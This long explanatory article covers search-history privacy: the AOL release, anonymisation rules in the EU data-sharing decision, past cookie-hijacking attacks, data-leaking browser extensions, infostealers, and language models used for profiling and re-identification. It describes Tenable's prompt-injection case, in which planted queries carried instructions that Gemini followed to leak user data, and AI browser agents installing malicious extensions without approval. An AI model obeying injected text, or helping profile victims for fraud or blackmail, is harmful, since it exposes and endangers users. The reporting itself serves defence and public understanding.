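On 4 August 2006, AOL's research division posted a file on its website for other researchers to use. It contained about 20 million queries from more than 650,000 people over three months. AOL had replaced each person's name with a number but used the same number for all of that person's queries, so anyone who downloaded the file could read each person's search history for those three months.

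User 4417749 had searched for numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a named housing development. Reporters from The New York Times compared clues in the log with phone listings and found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who let them publish her name. The surname and local searches pointed to her, and because all the searches were listed under the same user number, they also linked her to the searches about numb fingers and single men, which she might have wanted to keep private.

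AOL deleted the file by 7 August and called the release a mistake, but people had already copied it, and copies are still online. Bloggers picked out the strangest histories, and one history inspired a stage play. AOL's chief technology officer, Maureen Govern, resigned on 21 August, and the company reportedly fired the researcher who had released the file and his supervisor. A class-action lawsuit sought at least $5,000 for each person in the log. AOL settled it in 2013 for $5 million, or less than $8 a person.

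### Why ordinary searches identify people

People search for their own names, their streets, their relatives and the businesses near their homes. Many people make each of these searches, but very few make the same combination.

Suppose a search log covers 10 million people, of whom one in 1,000 looks for tradesmen in a particular small town, one in 2,000 looks up a particular surname, and one in 50 searches for single men. If these habits are independent, about five people share the first two, because 10,000,000 / (1,000 × 2,000) = 5. The expected number who share all three is 0.1, so anyone who does is probably the only one. Relatives often share a surname and live near one another, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher, but still small.

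Single queries are often unique too. Over 13 months, between 80% and 90% of the distinct queries typed into Google worldwide came from only one user, counting each query once however many people typed it. These figures come from the European Commission's July 2026 decision on sharing Google's search data, as described by PPC Land, a marketing news site.

That figure covers queries, not whole histories, and a unique query doesn't necessarily identify anyone. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* makes this distinction in its title. Perhaps only one person has ever typed "chess trap grand prix attack black rook", but the words don't reveal who it was. A query containing a full name and a home address reveals much more, although a neighbour or a delivery driver could have typed it.

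### Removing rare queries

A simple remedy is to publish a query only if at least k different people have typed it. This removes most passwords, account numbers and private addresses, but also many harmless queries.

Suppose a log contains ten searches. Six people typed "weather", and four others each typed something that nobody else did. Keeping only queries typed by at least three people (k = 3) removes those four, which make up 40% of the searches but 80% of the distinct queries.

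In March 2024, Google began offering rival search engines in Europe a dataset that included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. Google also withheld figures on how often people saw or clicked a result unless at least five signed-in users had viewed it. By Google's own figures, these two rules removed 30–40% of all searches and 90–100% of distinct queries. An outside estimate in PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* puts the losses at about 42% and more than 99%.

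The missing queries were the ones that rivals needed most. A small search engine can already answer "capital of switzerland", but it has few examples of unusual queries to learn from. Even Google has never before seen 15% of the queries it receives each day.

Only one company licensed the dataset, and it acquired just a small sample. The threshold was probably not the only reason. The data was also four and a half months old on average, contained totals instead of individual searches, and cost up to €9.9 million for a full quarter.

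In May 2026 Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar query that had passed the threshold. This would turn "bus from dundrum to red cow" into "dundrum to red cow", which has a similarity score of 0.97 but doesn't mention a bus. The Commission calculated that over 13 months fewer than 10% of distinct queries would keep their original wording.

### Breaking up histories

Publishing only queries made by some minimum number of people does not protect someone whose queries remain linked. Thirty people may well have searched for numb fingers, and thirty for a landscaper in a particular town, but perhaps only one person searched for both. The publisher therefore also has to delete the number that links each person's queries, which leaves a large set of separate searches.

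Removing the links between a person's searches takes away much of what search engines learn from. Privacy engineer Damien Desfontaines gives an example of his own in the blog post *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. He typed "grand prix", left the results without clicking, and then typed "grand prix attack", a chess opening. A search engine can learn from these two searches that some people who type "grand prix" don't want motor racing, but only if the searches are linked.

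### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee by limiting how much any one person's data can affect what a company publishes. Suppose that M is a method for turning a log into a published dataset, and that the logs D and D′ are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's searches. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs:

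P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failures. If ε is 0.69 and δ is zero, e^ε is about 2, so no output can be more than twice as likely with a person's searches as without them. An attacker who starts 50% sure that someone is in the log can become at most 67% sure, whatever else the attacker knows.

In 2009, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues described a way to publish queries from search logs that was designed to protect the people who typed them. The software first limits how many queries each person can contribute. It then counts each query, adds random noise to the count, and publishes the query only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30 and the noise, drawn from a Laplace distribution, shifts the count up or down by 2 on average. A query that 50 people typed is almost always published,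 while a query that one person typed is published about once in four million attempts.

A differentially private method that copies queries from the log must leave out almost all of those typed by only one person, which make up most of Google's distinct queries. If that person's searches were removed from the log, the method couldn't output such a query, so the first term on the right of the formula is zero. The query can therefore appear in the output with a probability of at most δ.

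Desfontaines, a paid adviser to the Commission on its decision, writes that formal guarantees of this kind would be "largely incompatible with achieving reasonable utility" for search engines. *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, by Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon, criticises the Commission's April 2026 draft for relying on rules of thumb. Both points are fair. To keep the rare queries, the Commission had to give up a formal guarantee.

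### What Google must share, and with whom

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data. The European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 sets out the details in more than 300 pages.

Google has to share each query's text, the results it displayed and their positions, and how people interacted with them, including how long they stayed on a page or hovered over a link. The data covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some results, and the first query of each AI Mode session. The Commission also considers the Gemini chatbot a way of using Google Search, but left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks. Google must remove the web addresses behind adverts.

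A company qualifies if its search service has at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and has operated there for two years. A company less than two years old needs more than €50 million in investment instead. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses serious security or data-protection risks.

Google wanted to exclude AI chatbots, arguing that they are virtual assistants, not search engines. The European Commission disagreed, because a chatbot that searches the web relies on a component that finds, indexes and ranks pages much as a search engine does. Chatbot companies may use the data to improve that component but not to train general-purpose language models. The Commission says recipients also can't use the data for advertising or consumer profiling.

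### How Google must anonymise the data

The decision combines the methods above in five steps.

| Step | What Google does | What the data loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove identifiers | Deletes account names, IP addresses, device IDs and exact times, but keeps the day | Search histories |
| Remove rare terms | Deletes a query if any name, address, number or word in it has appeared in the queries of 50 or fewer signed-in users over 13 months | 10% to 20% of distinct queries, including many harmless typing errors |
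| Remove long queries | Deletes queries longer than 95% of distinct queries in the same language (the limit for English is between 50 and 75 characters) | Detailed questions |
| Blur location and device | Gives only a region, a language and a type of device, and checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users share all three | Local detail, and queries from very small groups |
| Reconnect some queries | Links up to three queries in a row if the person clicked a suggestion or added words to the previous query | Nothing, since this step restores some information |

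If fewer than 1,000 users share a region, language and device type, Google replaces the region with the country. If the group is still too small, Google deletes the query. The regions usually have between 150,000 and 800,000 inhabitants, and the Commission says 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

The second step is the main difference from Google's earlier method, which counted how many people typed the whole query. The new rule counts how many used each part of it. In the Commission's example, software splits "john doe 200 wetstraat brussel 04 12 34 56 78 communications department" into a full name, an address, a phone number and two ordinary words. If 50 or fewer people have used the phone number, Google deletes the whole query. The query "vegan wedding cake antwerp" would stay in the data even if only one person had typed it, because all four words are common.

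If AOL had followed these rules, Arnold's searches for numb fingers and single men would probably still have been in the file. But nothing would have linked them to each other or to her surname, so the reporters would have had no history to follow.

The rules protect only the person who makes the search. If Alice searches for Bob, Google has to hide that the query came from Alice, but Bob's name can stay if enough people have searched for it. The shared dataset therefore still contains personal data about people like Bob, so recipients have to handle it under EU data-protection law.

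The Commission accepts that the five steps leave some risk. Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), which commented on the April draft, called for a clearer framework for anonymisation. The final decision treats the remaining risk as too high if an attacker could do any of the following:

- choose a particular person and, with significant probability, find some of their searches with high certainty
- choose a random search and, with significant probability, identify who made it with high certainty
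- identify a large number of people with high certainty by fairly simple methods

These tests set no numerical threshold for "significant probability" or "high certainty", so two experts could look at the same results and disagree about whether the data passes.

Contracts are supposed to make the remaining risk insignificant. Each recipient must keep the data in a separate system, delete it after 13 months, and never try to identify anyone or combine it with other records. An independent auditor must check the recipient's safeguards before any data arrives, again within six months, and every year after that.

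### Google's objections and the Commission's answers

Google argues that the data must be anonymous before it leaves the company, and that a contract can't make up for weak anonymisation. The recipients are search engines with their own records of many of the same people. Google says that if one of them secretly combined its records with Google's, neither Google nor the Commission could reliably detect it.

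The Commission's reply relies on draft guidelines it is preparing with the European Data Protection Board, a body of national privacy regulators. The draft allows contracts to address any risk that remains after Google has altered the data. A company that broke its contract would also lose access to data it had paid for and built products around.

That gives a search engine a good reason to follow the contract, but it has no effect on a thief, who isn't bound by it. The decision also requires encryption, access logs and other security measures. A thief who got past them would have separate searches without names, which are much less useful than a history stolen from someone's account.

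Google also says that its engineers broke the method in the April draft, re-identifying people in two hours. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* reports this claim and calls it plausible in light of earlier research. But the full test took at least two months, with 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts using a great deal of computing power on a week of Irish search data.

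The Commission answered that Google had picked the worst cases and had not shown that an attacker could find a chosen person, identify random searches or identify people in large numbers. According to Desfontaines, Google also largely failed to check whether its identifications were right. Google's tests are still good evidence that some searches can identify people, though they don't show how many. They also led to better protection. After the consultation and the tests, the Commission made the regions much larger and raised the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000.

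The two sides also interpret the same figures differently. In one week of European data, Google found about 2,400 queries that contained both a name and an exact address. The Commission considered such queries extremely rare and said some of the addresses could have belonged to doctors' offices. At that rate there would be about 125,000 a year, which is a lot even if it is a tiny share of all queries. However, Google counted them before applying the 50-user rule, which should remove most private addresses.

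Common words can also identify someone in combination, which is a harder problem for the Commission. An invented query such as "divorce lawyer for baker with deaf twins" contains no rare word and is short enough to keep. Anyone who knows such a baker might guess who typed it and learn something private from that one search. The Commission replies that the other steps also offer protection, but larger groups and missing histories do little to hide the identity of someone whose query describes them. The attacker would still have to guess whether the baker or a friend typed it.

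The Commission's two outside experts focused on whether an attacker could reconstruct search histories. In one test, a language model grouped searches that might have come from the same person, and the experts checked the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups by hand. Many of the model's groupings were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anyone. Five is a small sample, although the experts deliberately chose the most sensitive groups.

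They also measured how often an attacker could match one person's queries within a group of 1,000. The success rate was as low as 10% for queries on similar topics and close to chance for unrelated ones. This is reassuring, because an attacker has to connect unrelated searches to build a profile like the one in the AOL file. Very similar queries were easier to match. The experts' report gave a success rate of 20% in groups of 5,000, which the Commission corrected to about 50% after Google pointed out an error. However, matching two nearly identical queries usually reveals little more than either query does alone.

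Google criticised the tests for concentrating on English queries and on searches made on the same day. The tests also can't show how well the method will work against better language models. In June Google asked for 60 days to develop new measures and 30 days of independent testing, but the Commission said it had only six months by law to finish and could not extend the deadline. The Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the case sooner if new tests show a problem.

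Both sides have something to gain. Google benefits from keeping the data to itself and paid several people who took part in the Commission's public consultation. Desfontaines, who defends the method, helped design it.

Google appealed against the EU order on 29 September 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*, Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said that sharing such personal queries without adequate safeguards "would cause irreversible harm to user privacy". Google has also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order while the appeal is pending, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Unless the court suspends the order, Google must start sharing the data in January 2027.

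### The American order

Google faces a similar order in the United States. On 2 September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta's remedies ruling in the search antitrust case ordered Google to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and data on how people use its results, but not its advertising data. The remedy lasts six years, and competitors pay only the marginal cost of the data. In the EU, each recipient can get data for up to five years, but Google's duty to offer it has no fixed end.

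Jerome, Francis and Dewes (2026) say in *Anonymizing search click-and-query data while maintaining utility* that the privacy problem is much the same in both places, because both orders cover the text of queries and what people click. Jerome and Dewes work for DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that could benefit from the data. Google appealed against the American remedy in January 2026, and PPC Land's account of the case that September reported no decision on the appeal.

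## How search histories are stolen

Personalised output can reveal the search history used to produce it. Majumder and Shrivastava used the order of people's Google results to estimate their interests. In 2010 and 2011, two other groups of researchers recovered actual queries and clicked links by posing as the account holder and recording what Google displayed. Google has since blocked this method. In the more recent cases researchers have documented, the data was mostly taken through the browser, after people had installed the wrong extension or run malware by mistake.

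### The 2010 attack on search suggestions

In early 2010, Google encrypted Gmail and its login page but not ordinary searches. With each search, the browser sent the SID cookie, which identified the signed-in account. Someone monitoring the open wireless network in a café could copy the cookie and use it to pose as the account's owner.

Google often asked people to re-enter their password before showing the page that listed their searches, then called Web History. It had no such protection for the search box, which suggested a signed-in person's earlier queries as they typed. *Private Information Disclosure from Web Searches* (Castelluccia, De Cristofaro and Perito, 2010) showed that someone with a copy of the person's cookie could obtain these suggestions.

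Their program sent Google the first two letters of possible queries and recorded the past searches that came back. Trying every pair of letters would have taken 26² = 676 requests, so the program tried only the 121 most common pairs in English. Google returned at most three past searches per request. If a pair such as "co" returned three, there were probably more, so the program then tried three-letter beginnings that started with that pair.

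With about 440 requests per person, the program recovered an average of 65% of the queries that had led to a click. With about 2,000 requests, it recovered 81% of them. Google never suggested queries that hadn't led to a click, so with 440 requests the program recovered only 34% of all queries. The 34% figure may understate the loss of privacy, because the clicked queries were often corrected versions of vague or misspelled ones.

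The paper describes a tiny sample of ten volunteers but lists results for 12. The average of 440 requests fits only the first ten, and the average across all 12 is nearly 500. The researchers also simulated the attack on the search histories in the AOL file and recovered 64% of clicked queries, although they had to imitate how Google chose its suggestions.

Even a search for the weather on the café's network exposed the cookie, which gave access to searches the victim had made at home months earlier. In the researchers' survey of 68 people, 76.5% had made a search that they would be reluctant to reveal to an employer.

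Search results also leaked information. Google marked pages that a person had visited before, with the number of visits and the date of the last one. Someone with that person's cookie could search for a disease and see whether the person had read about it.

Castelluccia and colleagues also ran an exit node for Tor, a network designed to hide its users' identities. An exit node is a computer that passes Tor users' traffic to the open web. For a week, the researchers' software used the cookies of 872 people who had stayed signed in to Google while using Tor. These people had not volunteered, and the software kept only totals. It could retrieve the account holder's name in 75% of cases and past map searches in 79%.

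The researchers sent their report to Google on 23 February 2010. Google temporarily stopped suggesting people's past searches and made the Web History page available only over an encrypted connection. Encrypting that page alone would not have stopped the attack, because the program never opened it.

### The 2011 attack on clicked links

Google's results page later gained a filter that showed only pages the person had visited. *Show Me Your Cookie And I Will Tell You Who You Are* (Toubiana and Verdot, 2011) used this filter to recover the links that people had clicked. The attack still required the SID cookie, but it no longer involved guessing how each query began. A search for ".com" with the filter on returned visited pages with ".com" in their addresses.

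Ten volunteers ran the test on their own accounts and reported only how much it had found. The software made 15 general searches in less than five minutes and recovered between 11% and 82% of the links each person had clicked since January. Four searches recovered 37% on average, compared with 41% for all 15.

| Volunteer | Links clicked, January to July 2011 | Links recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
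| Lightest user | 88 | 72 | 82% |
| A middling user | 812 | 320 | 39% |
| Heaviest user | 3,059 | 351 | 11% |
| All ten together | 10,341 | 2,557 | 25% |

The attack recovered 25% of all links, but an average of 41% of each volunteer's links. The average is higher because it gives each volunteer equal weight, and people who searched a lot lost a smaller share of their history. They still usually lost more links, and the heaviest user lost almost five times as many links as the lightest.

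Unlike the earlier attack, this one left traces, because the 15 searches appeared in the victim's own history. But many victims might not have looked there. All ten volunteers had Web History turned on, but six had not known it existed.

### Why encryption closed this route

Google began encrypting searches by default for signed-in users in October 2011, and later for everyone. When a page's address begins with "https", the connection is encrypted, so other people on the network can see that a browser is contacting Google but can't read the query or the cookie.

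Encrypting only the search page would not have protected the cookie. The browser sent the same cookie to every service on google.com, and Toubiana and Verdot found that some of them, including Google Alerts, had no encrypted version. An attacker who controlled the wireless network could make the browser load an unencrypted page from one of these services and then copy the cookie. A website can prevent this by encrypting every page, or by marking the cookie as "secure" so that the browser never sends it over an unencrypted connection.

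Encryption protects a query only while it travels between the browser and the search engine. The browser has to handle the query as unencrypted text, and any software the browser trusts can read it too.

### Browser extensions that send out searches

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature, such as blocking adverts or translating pages. Many extensions have permission to read the address of every page a person visits, including search results pages, whose addresses contain the queries. Some can also read the pages themselves. Xie, Kasi Murali and colleagues (2024) built a system to track how Chrome extensions handle private data, because most earlier studies had looked at information about browsing rather than the contents of pages.

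The largest recent survey is by a security researcher or group using the name Q Continuum. Q Continuum (2026), in *Spying Chrome Extensions*, ran each extension in an isolated browser, made Google searches of different lengths, and measured how much data the extension sent out. An extension that ignores addresses should send the same amount whatever the length of the search. The test fitted a straight line to the measurements:

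data sent = R × length of the addresses visited + b

R is the leakage rate, and b is the amount of data the extension sends regardless of how long the addresses are. Suppose the addresses in a test grow from 1,000 to 5,000 characters in total, and the data sent grows from 3,000 to 7,000 bytes. R is then 4,000/4,000 = 1, which suggests that the extension is sending out every address in full. If the data stays at 3,000 bytes, R is 0. Q Continuum treated an R of 1 or more as certain leakage and checked everything above 0.1 by hand, because compression can lower R even when the extension sends complete addresses.

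| Stage | Extensions | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the Chrome Web Store | About 240,000 | Not reported |
| Tested, after filtering by permissions and popularity | 32,000 | Not reported |
| Flagged by the software | 363 | Not reported |
| Kept after inspection of the traffic | 287 | 37.4 million |
| Found leaking again in a check of about three minutes before publication | 153 | 27.2 million |

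In several of the messages that Q Continuum decoded, the extension sent the current search, the previous search and a user ID, which lets the recipient link one person's searches. Some extensions sent out only the search pages that a person visited.

Q Continuum also tested whether anyone used the data. The isolated browser visited web addresses that nobody else knew about, and the extensions sent these addresses to their operators. About two days later, outside computers began visiting the same addresses. One company's computers visited addresses that had leaked through 26 extensions. This is strong evidence that the addresses reached third parties, but it doesn't show whether the operators sold them or shared them some other way.

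### What the figure of 37.4 million means

The 37.4 million figure counts installs of extensions that sent out addresses, whether for good or bad reasons. An extension that warns about dangerous websites may have to send each address to a server to check it. In a blog post with the same title as the report, Q Continuum says Avast's security extension might be harmless for this reason. The list also includes Monica, an AI assistant with 3 million users, which sent addresses to a Google server that supplies website icons. Q Continuum was confident that this was not spying.

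Q Continuum calls the total a conservative lower bound, because the tests lasted less than an hour per extension and could not detect some kinds of traffic. Some extensions also start collecting data only after the user accepts a privacy policy. But the total counts anyone with two of the extensions twice, and it includes harmless cases. It is therefore a reasonable lower bound on leaking installs but a poor estimate of how many people are being spied on.

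It is also unclear why the short check didn't reproduce the leak in 134 of the 287 extensions. They may have stopped collecting data, needed a trigger that the check didn't provide, or stopped sending data when they detected the inspection.

Press reports dropped most of these distinctions. Hackread's *287 Chrome Extensions Caught Harvesting Browsing Data from 37M Users* says that all 287 were "actively stealing" people's web histories. SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data* gets its higher number by adding 30 fake AI assistants that the security company LayerX found in a separate investigation. Those 30 together had just over 260,000 downloads, so nearly all the users in the story come from Q Continuum's list.

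### Data sold under a privacy policy

Some companies formally disclose that they collect search histories. Q Continuum linked extensions with 10.1 million users to Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Similarweb said in a stock-market filing that it depends partly on data from its own and its partners' browser extensions. People who install its main extension must now tick boxes agreeing to the collection of all their browsing data. Q Continuum also attributes other companies' extensions to Similarweb, but mostly on circumstantial evidence, such as similar server arrangements.

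LayerX found 82 Chrome extensions, with more than 6.5 million users, whose privacy policies said they sold users' data. *Warning* (2026), a summary of the findings by the Thai government's cybersecurity team, ThaiCERT, describes the data collection as secret, but also explains that the policies disclosed it and that many people accept such policies without reading them.

A sale of this kind differs from theft because the seller has disclosed it and can in principle be held to its promises. People can read the policy, refuse to install the extension, or complain to a regulator if the company breaks its word. The privacy risk may still be similar once a buyer has the data. In *DataSpii*, Jadali traced browsing data from eight extensions to an online service that sold it to subscribers almost as soon as people visited the pages. The data included personal information and confidential company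 material. US regulators also brought a case against Avast for selling its users' browsing data.

A harmless extension can also start collecting search histories after it is sold. According to Q Continuum, developers of popular extensions often receive offers to buy them, with prices based on the number of active users. Someone who carefully checked an advert blocker when they installed it may not notice that it has a new owner.

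### The fake Perplexity extension

In June 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described a clearly deceptive browser extension called "Search for perplexity ai". It imitated Perplexity, an AI search service, with similar branding and a web address that resembled the real one.

Microsoft (2026) explains that the extension made itself the browser's default search engine. When someone searched from the address bar, the browser sent the query to the operator's server and then on to a real search engine. The person saw normal results and had little reason to suspect anything. Encrypting the connection didn't hide the query from the operator, whose server was at the other end.

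The extension also sent out text as the person typed, to fetch suggestions. Its operator could therefore receive queries that people deleted or abandoned before pressing Enter. If someone typed "am I being", stopped, and searched for something else, the operator would receive both the unfinished query and the final one.

The extension's files included a copy of the server's code, which recorded each request along with the IP address and browser details. This is good evidence that the operator meant to collect the queries. Microsoft suggests profiling and targeted advertising as possible uses but did not observe either, and it found no proof that the extension stole passwords. Microsoft does not report how many people installed the extension.

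Google removed the fake Perplexity extension from its store after Microsoft reported it. Malwarebytes' *Fake Perplexity Chrome extension spies on your searches* (2026) warns that people who had already installed it were still at risk. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already found other supposed AI tools that redirected people's searches and chatbot prompts to attackers.

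### Infostealers

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, cookies and browser data from a device. It can take the browser's entire existing history at once, including searches made long before the infection. The fake Perplexity extension could collect only what people typed after installing it.

Thieves package what they take from each device into a bundle of files called a log, then sell or share it. More than 110 million logs have circulated on underground platforms over the past five years, according to *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026). Ruellan analysed 53,896 of them from June to August 2025. They contained browser history, details of the device and a list of its files.

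These figures show that criminals routinely have access to browsing histories, but they don't measure how many people have had one stolen. Some of the 110 million logs may lack a history, and one device can produce several logs if it is infected more than once. Ruellan works for Flare, which supplied the data. Flare monitors underground markets and sells protection against this kind of crime, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though the logs are real.

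Most victims install the malware themselves. It usually comes disguised as pirated software, a game cheat or a free version of a paid program, often with instructions to turn off the computer's security features first. The most common disguise in Ruellan's sample was a tool for activating Microsoft software without paying, followed by add-ons for the Grand Theft Auto games. Ten brands accounted for 34% of the infections. Since the disguises attract particular kinds of people, such as gamers, the stolen histories are not a representative sample of the public.

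On a shared computer, malware may do the most harm to someone other than the person who downloaded it. It takes whatever is in the browser, so a teenager who downloads an infected game cheat can expose a parent's searches about a divorce.

The cookies in a log can reveal as much as the history. A cookie that keeps someone signed in may let a thief open the account without a password, much as the SID cookie did in 2010. A Google Account may hold years of searches, while Chrome's list holds 90 days, so a thief who gets in could find much more than the malware copied. The thief may not get in if the cookie has stopped working or Google asks for further proof of identity.

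### Chatbot conversations

Thieves also collect conversations with chatbots, which tend to be more detailed than search queries. Microsoft investigated two browser extensions that posed as AI assistants and copied parts of people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, including the chatbots' replies. The extensions also recorded almost every web address people visited, with an ID that stayed the same over time.

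The extensions had about 900,000 installs. Microsoft took that number from earlier reports, and its references include an investigation by the security company OX Security. Microsoft's own data showed activity in more than 20,000 organisations. The headline of eWeek's *Microsoft Alert* (2026) wrongly gives 900,000 as the number of extensions ("900K Chrome AI Extensions").

People could initially refuse the extensions' data collection, but later updates turned it back on. Microsoft found that in some cases, browsers with built-in AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user, had downloaded the extensions without asking for explicit approval. The extensions' names and descriptions had apparently misled the agents as well as people.

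Chatbot conversations can also become public without being stolen. In July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google's search results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations. Users had created links to share them and ticked a box that let search engines find the pages, probably without understanding what it meant. OpenAI soon removed the option. The following month, Forbes reported that more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were in search results. Grok's share button had made them public without a warning.

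The shared pages carried no account names, but what people wrote could still identify them, as in the AOL file. The extensions made people easier to identify, because the persistent ID linked all of a person's conversations to one another and to their browsing.

### Planting queries in someone's history

An attacker may also want to add searches to a history. Castelluccia and colleagues warned in 2010 that someone with a stolen cookie could insert compromising entries. The danger grew when AI assistants began to read search histories, because a language model may treat text in the history as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection.

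In 2025 the security company Tenable found that an attacker could use a malicious web page to plant queries in a visitor's search history without having their password or cookie. The planted queries contained instructions for Gemini, which at the time could use search history to personalise its answers. When the visitor later asked Gemini a question, the model read the planted queries along with the real ones and could follow the instructions. Tenable showed that an attacker could use this to obtain the visitor's location and information they had saved in Gemini.

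The flaw came from assuming that the account holder had typed every search in the history. Google has fixed it, so the attack Tenable demonstrated no longer works. But a planted query can cause harm without containing instructions. If someone added twenty ordinary searches about bankruptcy to a history, profiling software would have no obvious way to tell them from the owner's.

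## What a thief can learn by running the same models

A thief who copies someone's browser history can do most of what a search engine does with it: sort the queries into topics, combine them into a profile, and infer traits the person never stated. The thief knows far less than the search engine about other people's searches, but often knows exactly whose history it is.

### The search engine and the thief compared

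Most of a search engine's advantage over a thief comes from its other users. It can compare one person's searches with those of millions of people, check whether its predictions lead to clicks, and update the profile after every query. An infostealer usually gives the thief a single snapshot of the victim's browsing history, which covers up to 90 days if the victim uses Chrome.

But the snapshot also contains things the search engine lacks. Google records searches made on Google, whereas the browser's history also includes searches on Bing, Amazon or a pharmacy's website, and pages the person opened without searching. Infostealers also take saved passwords and the names, home addresses and phone numbers that browsers often save from forms. A thief can therefore often find the victim's name without the phone listings that reporters needed to identify Thelma Arnold from the AOL file.

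| Stage | Search engine | Thief with an infostealer log |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Years of searches and clicks on its own services, with constant updates | Recent pages from every site, up to the moment of the theft |
| Identifying the person | An account or a cookie | Often a name, an address and passwords |
| Classifying queries | Its own models, trained on users' clicks | A general-purpose language model |
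| Inferring traits | Comparison with millions of other users | Whatever the model learned from its training text |
| Checking the result | Clicks on results and adverts | The victim's other files, or the victim's reply to a message |
| Using the profile | Results, adverts and AI answers | Fraud, blackmail or resale |

Technology companies also avoid some topics that a thief would look for first. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) explains that in 2022 Meta removed options that let advertisers target people by political belief, health cause, sexual orientation or religious practice. Google tried to leave similar topics out of its Topics list. A thief can write a taxonomy of only these topics, with labels such as "affair", "abortion", "HIV" and "immigration problem".

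A blackmailer can tolerate many more errors than a doctor or a bank. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 stolen histories belong to people who are hiding an affair. A model with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 60 of them along with 495 other people, so its precision is 11%. The blackmailer loses almost nothing by sending the same threat to all 555, but it may do considerable harm to the 495 who were wrongly flagged, especially if a partner reads the message first.

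### How language models replaced the training data

A thief lacks training data like the Facebook profiles Bi and colleagues used, but no longer needs it, because a general-purpose language model can infer traits without labelled examples.

A search history is also short enough for a model to read all at once. Someone who searches 20 times a day makes 1,800 searches in 90 days. At four words each, that is 7,200 words, about the length of a long magazine article. The thief can paste in the list and ask for topics, a profile and likely traits in a single request.

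A language model can't replace all of the search engine's data. Bi and colleagues found unexpected links, such as the one between computer science and Jewish users, by counting what real people did. A language model captures such patterns only roughly, and its version may be stereotyped or out of date. It also lacks data on how common a query was last week, so it may treat a search that many people made after a news story as a sign of personal interest.

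*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* describes a 2026 test in which people played attackers and used language models in this way on real searches. The search data had been anonymised for sharing under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Google's Gemini filtered the records and grouped short runs of queries that seemed to come from the same person. For attacks that began with a named person, the testers had Claude or ChatGPT search conference programmes and professional directories, then put each person's details, likely language and region into a table. Gemini proposed matches between people and searches, with its reasoning and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

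The testers focused on public events because a person travelling to one may search for the venue and also for things near their home or workplace. The models did this without special training on search logs. A proposed match is a guess until someone checks it, even if the model gives it a high confidence score. A thief with a browser history has an easier task because all the searches already come from one browser.

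A company that offers a model over the internet can detect this kind of use and close the account, but it can't detect or stop a thief who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

### One history, three uses

Suppose an infostealer copies the ten-query history from the earlier examples, in which the person searched about cycling two months ago, debt one month ago and jobs today. Giving older searches less weight produces a profile of 18% cycling, 27% debt and 55% job-hunting. An advertiser, a lender and a fraudster would each use that profile differently.

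The advertiser cares about what the person wants now. Job-hunting has the largest share, so the advertiser shows a job site.

Three searches about debt suggest to a lender that the person may have trouble repaying, whether debt makes up 27% of the profile or 5%. The lender might refuse a loan or charge more for it. Respectable lenders are unlikely to buy stolen histories, but they could get similar information from a data seller. *AI Profiling Builds Scores From 150+ Data Points* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned in October 2026 that debt collection agencies were using AI to rank people without human review. That warning concerns ranking in general and isn't evidence that the agencies use search histories.

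The fraudster can use all three topics and their order. Someone who was worried about debt last month and began looking for work today might respond to a fake recruiter who offers an immediate start and asks for a "registration fee". A saved login shows which job site to imitate, and a saved address lets the fraudster invent a job nearby. The cycling searches are useful too if they include a particular bicycle shop, because a fake refund from that shop would look believable.

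| User | What matters in the profile | Likely action | If the profile is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | The most recent interest | Shows a job site | The person ignores an advert |
| Lender | Any sign of debt | Refuses a loan or raises its price | The person pays more or gets no loan, perhaps without learning why |
| Fraudster | Debt followed by job-hunting, plus saved logins | Poses as a recruiter | The fraudster tries someone else |

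Fraudsters can also tailor messages without stealing data. In *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes*, Huq and Sancho describe how AI can turn LinkedIn posts, images and other public material into profiles of targets with much less time, money and skill than before. Both work for Trend Micro, which sells protection against such attacks. People choose what to put on LinkedIn with employers in mind, so a stolen search history would probably reveal more about their money worries.

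### Inferring traits from adverts

Chen and colleagues tested whether a language model could infer people's traits from the adverts they had seen on Facebook. Australian volunteers answered a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser extension that recorded the adverts. After filtering, the data covered 891 people and 435,314 advert views between 2021 and 2023.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each advert, listing its subject, tone, brands and IAB categories. It then read the descriptions from one sitting and wrote a short summary of what they suggested about the person. Finally, it read all the person's summaries in order and guessed six traits. The researchers did not train it for the task.

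Two simple methods based on national statistics served as a comparison for the guesses. One picked answers at random in proportion to how common they are in Australia, and the other always picked the most common answer.

| Trait | Language model | Random, in proportion to national figures | Always the most common national answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 75% | 50% | 36% |
| Age, in seven bands | 41% | 15% | 21% |
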